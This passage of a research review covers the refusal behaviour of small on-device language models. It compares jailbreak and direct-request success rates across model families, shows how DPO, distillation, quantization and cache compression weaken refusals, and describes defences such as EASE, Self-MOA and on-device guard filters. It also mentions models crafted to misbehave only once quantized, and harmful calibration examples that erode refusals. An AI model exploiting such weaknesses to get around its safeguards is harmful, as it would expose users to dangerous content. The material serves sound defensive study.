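| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 35.7%; 1.7B: 24.3%; 4B: 22.9%; 14B: 20.0% |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B: 11.4%; 1.8B: 52.9%; 4B: 11.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 21.4%; 3B: 27.1% |
| SmolLM | 0.135B: 48.6%; 0.36B: 68.6%; 1.7B: 71.4% |

With only 70 questions per model, differences of about ten points could be chance. The larger differences show no consistent relationship with size. The rate of harmful answers falls with size in StableLM 2 and rises with size in SmolLM, possibly because the smallest SmolLM often fails to write anything coherent enough to count as harmful. In Qwen1.5, the middle model has by far the highest rate. Something other than size must explain that result and could also explain the StableLM gap, since the two StableLM models may have had different safety training.

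Across all 59 small models, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model's size was related to its average attack success rate. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero.

But that average covers eleven kinds of jailbreak as well as direct requests. Larger models did worse against some of the elaborate jailbreaks, probably because they were better at following them. The correlation with size was +0.44 for one such method and +0.50 for another. The average could therefore hide an advantage for larger models on direct requests, and the results for individual models suggest there is one. Only 2 of the 18 models with at least two billion parameters answered more than half of the direct requests, compared with 20 of the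 41 smaller models.

Much of this gap reflects who made the models. Wang and colleagues divide the 15 families into a more robust group (Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM and DeepSeek's distilled models) and a weaker group of the other nine. The table shows how many models answered more than half of the direct requests.

| Group of families | Below 2 billion parameters | 2 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
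| More robust | 1 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
| Weaker | 19 of 26 | 2 of 4 |

The researchers formed the groups from the results, so the difference between the rows was bound to be large. The comparison within the top row is more informative. In families that generally refuse well, nearly all the models below two billion parameters also stayed under half. The weaker families include only four larger models, too few to tell whether size helps.

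#### What the correlations with ability and data mean

For direct requests, the rate of harmful answers has a correlation of −0.71 with a model's MMLU score and −0.49 with the number of tokens in its training data. Both correlations are much stronger than the one between model size and the overall average. Models with more general knowledge and more training text tended to answer fewer harmful requests.

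These correlations are useful for predicting refusals, even from a model's MMLU score alone, but they do not show that adding knowledge or text would make a given model refuse more. A company that can afford to train on trillions of tokens can probably also afford refusal training, which would produce both correlations even if knowledge and text had no effect of their own. The 59 models are also not independent cases, since members of a family share data and methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that makers often keep their data and methods secret, which limits causal conclusions even within a family.

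General ability does not by itself make a small model refuse harmful requests. Phi-2 rarely refused, although it scored 56.7% on MMLU in Microsoft's tests, close to the 58.4% that Shi and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-3B. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on 15,582 harmful questions and answers to remove their existing refusals. Scores on four general tests, including MMLU, changed by no more than about 1% on average. Knowledge may still help a model with refusal training recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar words.

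Training can also make small models refuse more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues took three models from the weaker families, one with only 500 million parameters, and trained them on a changing pool of jailbreak prompts. The average success rate of attacks on these models fell from 58% to 10%, although one multi-turn jailbreak worked almost as well as before. These averages do not measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests. Still, the result suggests that the models had answered so many harmful requests because of their earlier training, and that they were not too small to learn to refuse.

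### How helpfulness training can wear refusals away

A model can also lose refusals it has already learned. MiniCPM-2B comes in two versions, one with only SFT and one that then went through DPO. The SFT version gave harmful answers to 13 of 70 direct requests (18.6%), and the DPO version to 32 of 70 (45.7%). The difference is too large to be chance, and the comparison is better than most because the two versions share their size and earlier training.

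Wang and colleagues conclude that an added DPO stage raised attack success by 10–40% in most cases. That range includes jailbreaks, and the evidence for direct requests comes largely from MiniCPM. They also compared two models from H2O's Danube family before and after DPO. The original Danube's rate on direct requests was 61.4% before and 60.0% after, possibly because it refused few requests to begin with. Danube2's rate rose from 41.4% to 51.4%, a difference of seven answers that could easily be chance.

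The formula for DPO suggests how training might weaken refusals. Suppose a user asks a harmless question about household chemicals, and the raters prefer a full explanation to an answer that opens with an apology and a warning. DPO then makes the apologetic answer less likely. Refusals of harmful requests often open with the same words, so they may become less likely too. If the data contains no pairs in which a refusal is the preferred answer, DPO does not counter this effect.

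Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation, and they observed that models with the added stage often began by refusing and then complied. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A proper test would run DPO twice from the same SFT model with the same helpfulness data, adding refusal pairs to only one run.

#### Reasoning models distilled without safety data

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek used this method to produce small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on reasoning generated by its large model, R1.

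The distilled Qwen models answered 27.1% of direct requests harmfully at 1.5 billion parameters and 51.4% at 7 billion. When reasoning about harmful requests, they nearly always began by treating the request as a problem to solve, without considering whether to help. Yi and colleagues found a larger gap with a different judge. Across their five prompt sets, DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama answered an average of 47.4% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for Llama 3 at the same size.

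These comparisons do not show whether distillation removed refusals or whether the original model rarely refused to begin with. Wang and colleagues therefore tested two more 1.5-billion-parameter models, STAR1 and RealSafe, whose makers had included reasoning about safety in the distillation data. The table gives averages over direct requests and the eleven jailbreaks, so the figure for DeepSeek's model differs from its 27.1% on direct requests alone.

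| Distilled model, 1.5 billion parameters | Safety reasoning in the data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Apparently little or none | 28.9% |
| STAR1 | Yes | 6.7% |
| RealSafe | Yes | 1.6% |

The difference is so large that the main problem is probably the content of the data rather than distillation itself. The results also show that a model this small can learn to refuse even under attack. But these averages leave out harmless requests, so the table does not show that RealSafe is the most useful of the three.

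### EASE: reasoning about safety only when it is needed

A model taught to reason about safety tends to do so for every request, including harmless ones, and on a phone each additional token takes time and battery power. Shi and colleagues designed EASE to limit this reasoning to prompts that the model would otherwise misjudge.

The training has two phases. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter teacher model receives 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a written policy for that type of harm, and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A guard model removes any harmful answers. In the second phase, the small model trains on what remains without seeing the policies, so it has to learn them from the teacher's reasoning. Very large reasoning models were less effective teachers than the 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because their reasoning was too complex for the small model to imitate.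 A 7-billion-parameter teacher sometimes produced harmful answers itself.

The second phase teaches the model when to reason. The researchers gave the original small model 10,000 disguised harmful prompts, selected 1,500 that it had failed to refuse, and paired them with the teacher's reasoning. They then trained the small model on these examples, along with 1,000 plain harmful requests paired with immediate refusals and 1,750 ordinary tasks paired with immediate answers.

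The table compares EASE with the original model, plain refusal training, and a method in which the model reasons about every request. StrongREJECT contains plain harmful requests, while WildJailbreak contains disguised ones. WildChat contains malicious requests that real people sent to ChatGPT, some plain and some disguised. The last column shows the average answer length on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with harmless questions.

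| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | WildJailbreak | MMLU score | Tokens per harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 4.8% | 32.2% | 42.8% | 58.1% | 29 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.6% | 17.3% | 23.3% | 57.5% | 30 |
| Reasoning every time | 1.0% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 57.4% | 317 |
| EASE | 1.0% | 11.9% | 6.9% | 57.7% | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.8% | 40.3% | 32.5% | 58.4% | 27 |
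| Plain refusal training | 0.7% | 26.1% | 12.7% | 56.9% | 29 |
| Reasoning every time | 0.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% | 57.0% | 340 |
| EASE | 0.3% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 57.2% | 33 |

EASE saves tokens. Models trained with it never reasoned about safety on the general tests and rarely on StrongREJECT, but did so for about 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts. EASE also reduced harmful answers to disguised requests far more than plain refusal training did.

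For the plain requests in StrongREJECT, refusal training, the simpler method, achieves most of the benefit. Out of 313 requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 15 harmfully at first, 5 after refusal training and 3 after EASE. A maker mainly concerned about users who give up at the first refusal may therefore not need safety reasoning. However, both original models answered at least six times as many WildChat requests as StrongREJECT requests. Even if disguised prompts explain some of the difference, tidy test questions may not represent what people actually type.

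The results may also overstate EASE's benefits a little. The same guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, removed harmful answers from the training data and judged the final tests, so the trained models may have learned to give harmful answers that it fails to detect. General ability drops only slightly, by at most about one point on MMLU. But MMLU, HellaSwag and mathematics problems contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they are poor tests of over-refusal. Unlike Phi-2, all the tested models had already had some safety training before EASE.

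### Self-MOA: automated scoring in place of human raters

Saha and colleagues at Samsung developed Self-MOA to address the cost of human labels. The method uses weak supervision, in which imperfect automated scorers replace people. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Self-MOA runs for 15 rounds. In each round, one helper model expands 1,000 harmful prompts and another rewrites them to hide their intention. The small model writes several answers to each prompt. One scorer rates the answers for safety and another rates them for helpfulness. The program turns answers with sufficiently different scores into preference pairs. After about 1,000 pairs, it trains the small model with a variant of DPO that gives safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness 0.01. The program also trains the helper models on prompts that drew out harmful but helpful answers, so later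 rounds concentrate on the small model's remaining weaknesses.

Scoring helpfulness separately matters most for people in distress. Saha and colleagues give the example of a depressed user who asks about ways to end their life. An answer that declines, offers support and points to a crisis line is as safe as a bare refusal and much more helpful, but a test that only counts harmful answers would score them the same. Self-MOA gives helpfulness a weight of only 0.01, though, so it may not push the model strongly towards the better answer.

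On prompts designed to elicit harm, Self-MOA improved the average safety score by 41.2% and reduced helpfulness by 9.4%. Some of that loss is intended, because the scorer may count compliance with a harmful request as helpful. The 4.1% loss on harmless prompts is more informative. Training on about 70,000 examples from a human-labelled dataset reduced helpfulness on harmless prompts slightly more, by 4.8%, and improved safety less, even though it used six to eleven times as many examples as Self-MOA. These percentages are changes in the scorers' ratings, so a 41.2% improvement does not mean that the models gave 41.2% fewer harmful answers.

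A maker should also expect smaller gains than Saha and colleagues reported, because they measured improvement from models whose refusals they had first removed to isolate the effect of Self-MOA. Their experiment shows that a model with one or two billion parameters can learn safer behaviour from automated scores, but not that Self-MOA would improve Llama-3.2-1B as Meta released it. The researchers expect that results may differ for models that already have safety training.

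## What quantization does to refusals

Most people who run a small model on their own device load a compressed copy of the weights its maker trained, with about 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party has often made this copy with a single command. The copy is nearly as capable as the original, and people usually assume that it refuses the same requests.

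In one experiment, 4-bit copies running on a phone gave more harmful answers than the 16-bit originals on a server. In other tests, some with better controls, quantized copies gave more harmful answers in some cases and fewer in others. A few 4-bit copies lost more than half of their refusals while many lost hardly any, and the number of bits did not predict how many a copy lost.

### Rounding a weight to 4 bits

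Four bits can represent only 16 different values. To make the best use of them, a quantization program splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.84, the simplest scheme divides the range from zero to 0.84 into seven equal steps of 0.84 ÷ 7 = 0.12. A weight of 0.31 is 2.58 steps from zero, so the program stores the nearest whole number, 3. When the model runs, it multiplies 3 by 0.12 and uses 0.36 in place of 0.31.

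| Original weight | Stored number | Weight the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.36 | +0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −0.20 | −2 | −0.24 | −0.04 |

The program also has to store the step size for each group, and many formats add an offset. In the format that Kaya tested most, this brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, so a model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.7 GB instead of 6 GB. Eight bits allow 127 steps on each side of zero, so 0.31 becomes 0.311. The largest possible error in this group falls from 0.06 to about 0.003.

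Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, choose the stored numbers more carefully by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model. AWQ protects the weights that matter most for the sample, and GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for errors it has already introduced. Both are designed to keep the model's calculations close to the original. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this goal does not specifically protect the model's refusals.

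### From a rounding error to a changed answer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model replying to the phishing request gives a score of 12.0 to a first word that would open a refusal and 11.8 to one that would open a compliant answer, so refusal leads by 0.2. These scores depend on a huge number of weights, each slightly wrong after rounding. Most of the errors cancel out, but suppose the remainder lowers the refusing word's score by 0.2 and raises the complying word's by 0.1. The complying word now leads by 0.1, and a program that always picks the highest-scoring word starts to comply. If refusal had originally led by 4, the same errors would not have changed which word was picked.

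Errors can also push a compliant reply towards a refusal. The change is much less abrupt if the program picks words at random according to their probabilities. If these two words were the only candidates, the chance of a compliant opening would rise from 45% to 52%.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) supports this account with evidence from another type of model, an encoder that makes decisions about text instead of writing it. Rounding to 8 bits changed about one decision in 200, 4 bits about one in 20, and 3 bits about one in seven. Most of the decisions that changed had small margins before rounding. Chat models may be especially sensitive near the start of a reply, because earlier research cited by Kaya found that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens.

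### The phone and server experiment

Nakka and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) compared Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and RedPajama-3B running with 16-bit weights on a Linux server with a graphics card and with 4-bit weights on a OnePlus 12 phone. They gave each version all 939 prompts in Do-Not-Answer, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into six types, such as refusing, disputing the premise and replying with caution. They counted an answer as harmful only if it directly did what the prompt asked.

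| Model | Harmful answers, 16-bit on server | Harmful answers, 4-bit on phone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 60 (6.4%) | 88 (9.4%) |
| Phi-2 | 230 (24.5%) | 302 (32.2%) |
| RedPajama-3B | 10 (1.1%) | 268 (28.5%) |

The phone versions also agreed with stereotypes more often in nearly every setting. The privacy results were mixed, with Gemma-2B leaking less personal information on the phone in three of five settings.

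The rise in harmful answers is unlikely to be due to chance. If each run is treated as an independent sample, Gemma-2B's increase of 28 answers is about 2.4 times its standard error, and Phi-2's increase of 72 is about 3.7 times. Something about the phone set-up probably caused the rise. Nakka and colleagues attribute it to quantization, but their design can't separate the effect of quantization from the effects of several other differences.

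#### What differed besides the number of bits

The server ran the models with the Transformers library, while the phone used MLC-LLM. Nakka and colleagues report using each model's default chat template, but the two programs may have formatted the prompts differently. Any difference would matter most for a base model such as Phi-2, which has no refusal training to tie its behaviour to a particular format.

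Both versions picked words at random, at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words, and a setting of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, although here the program also excluded the least likely words. Much of the resulting variation averages out over 939 prompts, so it probably doesn't explain the totals. The researchers also found that the phone's answers often differed greatly in wording from the server's, and took this as a sign of quantization's effect. The random choice of words weakens that evidence, because two runs of the same weights would also have produced different answers at this temperature.

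Nakka and colleagues did not test an intermediate precision either. They explain that the 8-bit and 16-bit versions needed more memory than the phone allows one app. They could still have run a 4-bit copy on the server, which would have shown whether the harmful answers came from the quantized weights or the phone software.

RedPajama's result is the hardest to attribute to rounding. Its maker describes no refusal training, yet the server version gave harmful answers to only 1% of the prompts. It also agreed with only 1% of stereotypes, even when the instructions encouraged it to, and leaked no personal information in the privacy tests. Some of those tests gave the models examples of leaking, after which the 16-bit versions of Gemma-2B and Phi-2 leaked 89% to 97% of the time. A model that returned empty or irrelevant text would also score near zero on all these measures. Nakka and colleagues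 do not report such a fault, but someone should read the server version's answers before treating the jump from 10 to 268 as lost safety.

Excluding RedPajama, harmful answers in the experiment rose by about a third for Phi-2 and by about half for Gemma-2B. If quantization caused the increase, it would still matter to a company putting Gemma-2B on phones.

### Tests in which refusals held up

Yi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with one AWQ and two GPTQ versions, one of them at 8 bits. They found no obvious weakening, and in some cases the compressed model resisted slightly better. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the Qwen2.5 series. AWQ did best, reducing the attack success rate by 15.9%.

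These results are weak evidence about direct requests. Yi and colleagues tested the compressed models only with jailbreaks, and Wang and colleagues averaged direct requests with eleven other methods. The improvement was greatest against attacks that use the model's internals to search for a string of characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that compression suppresses the stray features that such attacks exploit. Even if they are right, a plain question doesn't exploit those features.

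A larger study reached a similar conclusion with more kinds of model. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, the attack success rate was no higher in the 4-bit AWQ version than in the 16-bit version. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest at 16 bits, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

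Prasad and Pal also found that raising the temperature made vulnerable models much less consistent, though their average rates changed only modestly. A user who regenerates a refused answer may therefore gain more from random word choice than from quantization. Higher temperature and quantization did not usually reinforce each other's effects.

Results for somewhat larger models are also fairly reassuring. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of a set of harmful English prompts at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Another method, SmoothQuant, reduced Gemma-7B's unsafe answers to zero, but only because 99.8% of the model's output was invalid.

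An earlier study by Hong and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), compared quantization with pruning, which removes weights. According to Nakka and colleagues, its main result was that quantization preserves a model's trustworthiness better than pruning does. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes improves trustworthiness.

### Isolating the effect of precision

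A fair test starts from one set of weights and makes copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It runs them in the same program, with identical tokens in the prompt, and always picks the most likely word. A judge then labels the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and the researcher compares the labels request by request:

shift = (requests only the 4-bit copy answers − requests only the original answers) ÷ all requests

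The 8-bit copy is a control. Its weights are so close to the original's that any change in its answers shows how unstable the labels are.

Kaya ran a test of this type in November 2026 on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. When Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let each model continue, the 8-bit copies received a different label from the original on 3% to 10% of requests. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, leaving net shifts of about one point. Finding requests that only a compressed model answers is therefore not evidence that compression made it less safe.

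*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports a model that refused a direct harmful request at 16 bits but answered it in full at 4 bits. This case shows that the flip in the earlier illustration can happen in practice, but it does not show that flips towards compliance are more common than flips towards refusal.

At 4 bits, Kaya found two shifts that the instability of the labels could not explain, and they went in opposite directions.

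After 4-bit quantization, Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a compliant reply that Kaya had started for it. The share of 562 harmful requests that drew harmful content rose 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 requests drawing it only from the 4-bit copy and 33 only from the original. Kaya's own reading of a sample of the answers gave a larger but much less certain estimate of 19.4 points. Without the forced opening, which is closer to ordinary use, the original almost never complied and the increase was smaller.

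At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B carried out 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench, with no forced opening, also fell, by 5 points. The model's judgement had not improved, because the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, though it refused ordinary safe requests about as often as before. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

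#### Rounding compared with random noise

Kaya then asked whether any small disturbance of the weights would have the same effect. If E is the rounding error in a weight W, the 4-bit copy in effect uses W + E. Kaya built other copies that used W + a × E, as well as copies with random errors of the same overall size. In the worked example, W is 0.31 and E is +0.05, so the 4-bit copy uses 0.36 and the copy with a = −1 would use 0.26.

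The shifts in the six random copies of each model went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and doubling them made it larger. The direction of the shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in each copy. This helps explain why studies disagree even about the same model, since two programs that both produce 4-bit weights leave different errors.

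Results varied across other quantization formats. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted about as much as the standard one, but an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B did not shift. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format for llama.cpp, had no significant effect on either model.

Kaya tested three models of similar size and cut their answers off at 128 tokens, often before it was clear whether the model would comply. A language model assigned most of the labels and missed some harmful answers. Still, Kaya held the software, prompts and word choice constant, so these results are much stronger evidence about precision than the comparison between a phone and a server.

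### Copies that lost most of their refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest drops in refusals of direct requests. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models, and used requests from AdvBench. The table shows the AWQ and GPTQ copies whose refusal rates fell by at least 12 points while the quality of their ordinary answers held up. Quality is measured by BERTScore, which scores how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning.

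| Model and method | Change in refusals, points | Change in BERTScore, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −12.3 | −0.3 |

A developer who checked only quality could have approved all seven. The original Llama-3.2-1B refused most of these requests, so the change would determine whether a user who gives up at the first refusal gets an answer.

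The exact size of the losses is less certain. In a separate count by a judge model, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, which is still very large. The figures in the table apparently come from matching refusal phrases. Weakened copies tended to open their refusals in more varied words, so a phrase list may have missed some. Phi-2's loss is puzzling because it implies that the original refused at least 55% of the requests despite having had no refusal training. The model may have picked up refusals from its training text, or the count may have included answers that only sounded like refusals.

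Kadadekar's results for Q4_K_M were far better. According to the judge, the refusal rate changed by no more than 2.7 points in any of the six copies, which agrees with Kaya's finding for two other copies. This is good news for llama.cpp users, although Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after all the safety checks. The risk grew below 4 bits. The refusal rate fell by 13.6 points for Llama-3.2-1B in a 3-bit format and by 11 to 12 points for two 7-billion-parameter models in a 2-bit format.

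Yi and colleagues saw no obvious harm from quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B with AWQ or GPTQ, but in Kadadekar's audit of the same model, quality and refusals fell together in both quantized copies. The different prompts may be part of the reason, but a faulty conversion is another possibility. Kaya, for example, had to discard a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B that had stopped predicting text properly. The quantization method is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular file is.

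### When quantization includes more training

Some methods train the model further during or after rounding to adapt it to coarser weights. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. AQLM trains the model after compressing it, LLM-QAT retrains all the weights with the rounding in place, and QLoRA trains a small set of weights added to a compressed model. Before quantization, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of AdvBench requests. The table shows Llama-2's harmful-answer rates after training on ten harmless examples.

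| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization damages safety and that 4 bits are worse than 8, but the extra training is a more likely cause than rounding. The difference between 8 and 4 bits is at most two points, while the gap from the original is 15 to 42 points. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit copies should have done much better than the 4-bit ones, since their rounding errors are many times smaller. Running the same training without rounding would settle the question.

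The content of the training examples mattered far more than the number of bits. When the ten examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, the 4-bit rates rose to 77.4% with AQLM and 85.3% with QLoRA. Ten examples are easy to overlook in a calibration file, so whoever compresses the model needs to know what the file contains.

*Q-resafe* also reports a rate of 42.4% for a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-2, but this is not comparable with the original's 0.3% because Chen and colleagues measured it at a temperature of 0.95, with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. They report that under those settings quantization raised the rate from 29.8% to 42.4%, so most of the apparent increase from 0.3% came from the sampling.

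### Other kinds of compression

Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, is another way to shrink it. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* found that pruning could make refusals fail quickly in small models, though the effect varied widely between them. Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its safety even with a fifth of its weights removed. Low-rank factorization instead replaces a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones. According to Nakka and colleagues, Asante and colleagues found in *Decomposed Trust* (2026) that models compressed this way had trouble protecting personal information and making ethical judgements. That study does not bear on quantization, although low-rank factorization and quantization can look alike to someone choosing a file to download.

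A program can also compress the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, without changing the weights. This cache grows with the conversation. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its ability to predict text worsened by only about 3%. No number of bits was safe for every model. A developer who tests a 4-bit model and later compresses its cache to allow longer chats would need to test it again.

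### Keeping refusals through compression

Researchers have tried to restore refusals after quantization and to preserve them during it. Chen and colleagues' remedy, also named Q-resafe, uses the original model to help build a set of safety examples. It then applies DPO to the compressed copy, changing only the weights that matter most for safety to limit the loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues report that this restores safety to its original level. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes a related repair that moves the compressed weights back towards values associated with safe behaviour.

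*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* argues that patching a model after quantization requires extra data and gives up some of the efficiency gains, so it preserves safety during quantization itself. *Q-realign* (2026) also works during that step, but on models that have already lost refusals through fine-tuning. It adjusts the quantization settings to restore the model's internal separation of harmful from harmless requests, which took under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. A maker could also act earlier, as in *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), which changes the safety training so that refusals better withstand later changes to the weights.

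Kaya recommends choosing an 8-bit file where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy in that study shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M has the best record in the two studies that included it. Either choice still requires sending the compressed copy and the original the same harmful and harmless requests and comparing their answers. The usual check, which measures how well the copy still predicts text, can miss a real change. In one of Kaya's experimental copies of Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points while that measure hardly changed.

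The comparison also guards against deliberate tampering. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that someone can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but worse once quantized.

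## Filters small enough to run beside the model

If a small model refuses too little because of its training or compression, the developer can add a guard model to the app, as cloud services routinely do. On a phone, the guard takes memory, battery power and processor time from the model it protects, so most guards built for data centres are too large. Some filters are small enough, and the smallest has 15 million parameters and takes about a seventh of a second to run. In ordinary use, however, it would probably block far more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

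### What a guard costs on a device

Llama Guard 3-1B is Meta's one-billion-parameter guard, fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B to label text as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) measured the compute and memory needed to run this guard beside a chat model of the same size. Running both took 4.6 billion arithmetic operations per token, instead of 2.1 billion for the chat model alone, and twice the memory. The guard adds relatively less overhead to a larger chat model. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes about 0.6 GB, compared with 1.7 GB for a model with 3 billion parameters.

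Larger models also use more energy. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two tiny models on an Orange Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The model with 28 million parameters used 31 millijoules per token, and the one with 135 million used 141.

Their measurements also give an idea of the delay. The larger of the two models read text at 401 tokens per second, wrote it at 77, and produced its first token after 0.15 seconds. Suppose a guard of the same size and speed checks each answer before the user sees it. The chat model would need about four seconds to write 300 tokens, and the guard would need almost another second to read the prompt and the answer, so the user would wait nearly five seconds for the first word. A 3-billion-parameter model on the same board would take much longer.

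### Checking the prompt, the finished answer or each word

Checking only the prompt avoids most of this wait. The guard reads a short text once, and if it blocks the prompt, the app doesn't have to run the chat model. But the guard runs before there is an answer to check. It may miss a conversation that drifts towards harm through innocent-looking messages, and it may block a question that the model would have answered safely.

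A guard that reads the finished answer has more information to judge by. If someone asks for a phishing email and the model explains how to recognise one instead, the guard can let the answer through. However, the user has to wait longer, and the device uses battery power to write answers that the guard then blocks.

The third option is to check each word as it appears, which lets the user start reading at once and the app stop the text when the guard flags it. By then the user may have read something harmful. The guard also has to classify unfinished sentences, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 300 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the app would cut off 26% of harmless answers (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Consecutive checks cover nearly the same text, so the real share would be lower, but the developer would still need a higher threshold for flagging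 text than with a single check.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from 2025, comes in two versions. One reads a whole prompt or answer and writes a verdict. The other, called Stream, has extra classification layers that label each token as the chat model produces it. Both can label text as safe, unsafe or controversial, which lets a developer choose how to treat borderline requests. The models have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only the smallest is practical to run alongside a chat model on a phone. It would add about 15% to the memory that a 4-billion-parameter chat model needs for its weights, but it would double the memory for a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

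### LiteLMGuard

LiteLMGuard, which Nakka and colleagues designed for phones, checks only the prompt. It is a separate classifier inside the chat app, so it works with any chat model. If it labels a prompt answerable, the app passes the prompt to the model. Otherwise, the app blocks it.

To train the classifier, the researchers built a dataset called Answerable-or-Not. For each of the 61 specific harm categories in Do-Not-Answer, they asked GPT-4o to write 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it could not, which gave 2,440 prompts in total. Keyword rules had failed in early trials because they did not generalise to varied wording, so the researchers compared seven neural networks. The best was ELECTRA, an older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Fine-tuning a network of this type took no more than half an hour on one graphics card.

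ELECTRA classified 97.75% of the test prompts correctly with only 15 million parameters, but the test was probably easy. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test prompts, so they are likely to be phrased similarly. A much simpler model, which averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order, reached 94.67%. Vocabulary alone must therefore be enough to classify most of the prompts, and a filter can do well on such a test without learning to tell a request to kill a frozen program from a request to kill a person.

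LiteLMGuard learned to predict which questions GPT-4o labels as ones it can't answer, and these only partly overlap with harmful questions. GPT-4o may be unable to answer a question because the answer would be dangerous or because it lacks the information, as with a stranger's home address.

#### Speed and blocked answers

The filter took about 135 milliseconds on average on three phones, a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21. The average for each phone and prompt set ranged from 105 to 157 milliseconds, though a few prompts on the Pixel took up to 480. Few users would notice this delay before an answer that takes several seconds to write.

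Nakka and colleagues then tested the filter with seven small chat models, using direct requests and two kinds of jailbreak. On average it reduced unsafe answers by at least 87%, calculated as

reduction = 1 − (unsafe rate with the filter ÷ unsafe rate without it)

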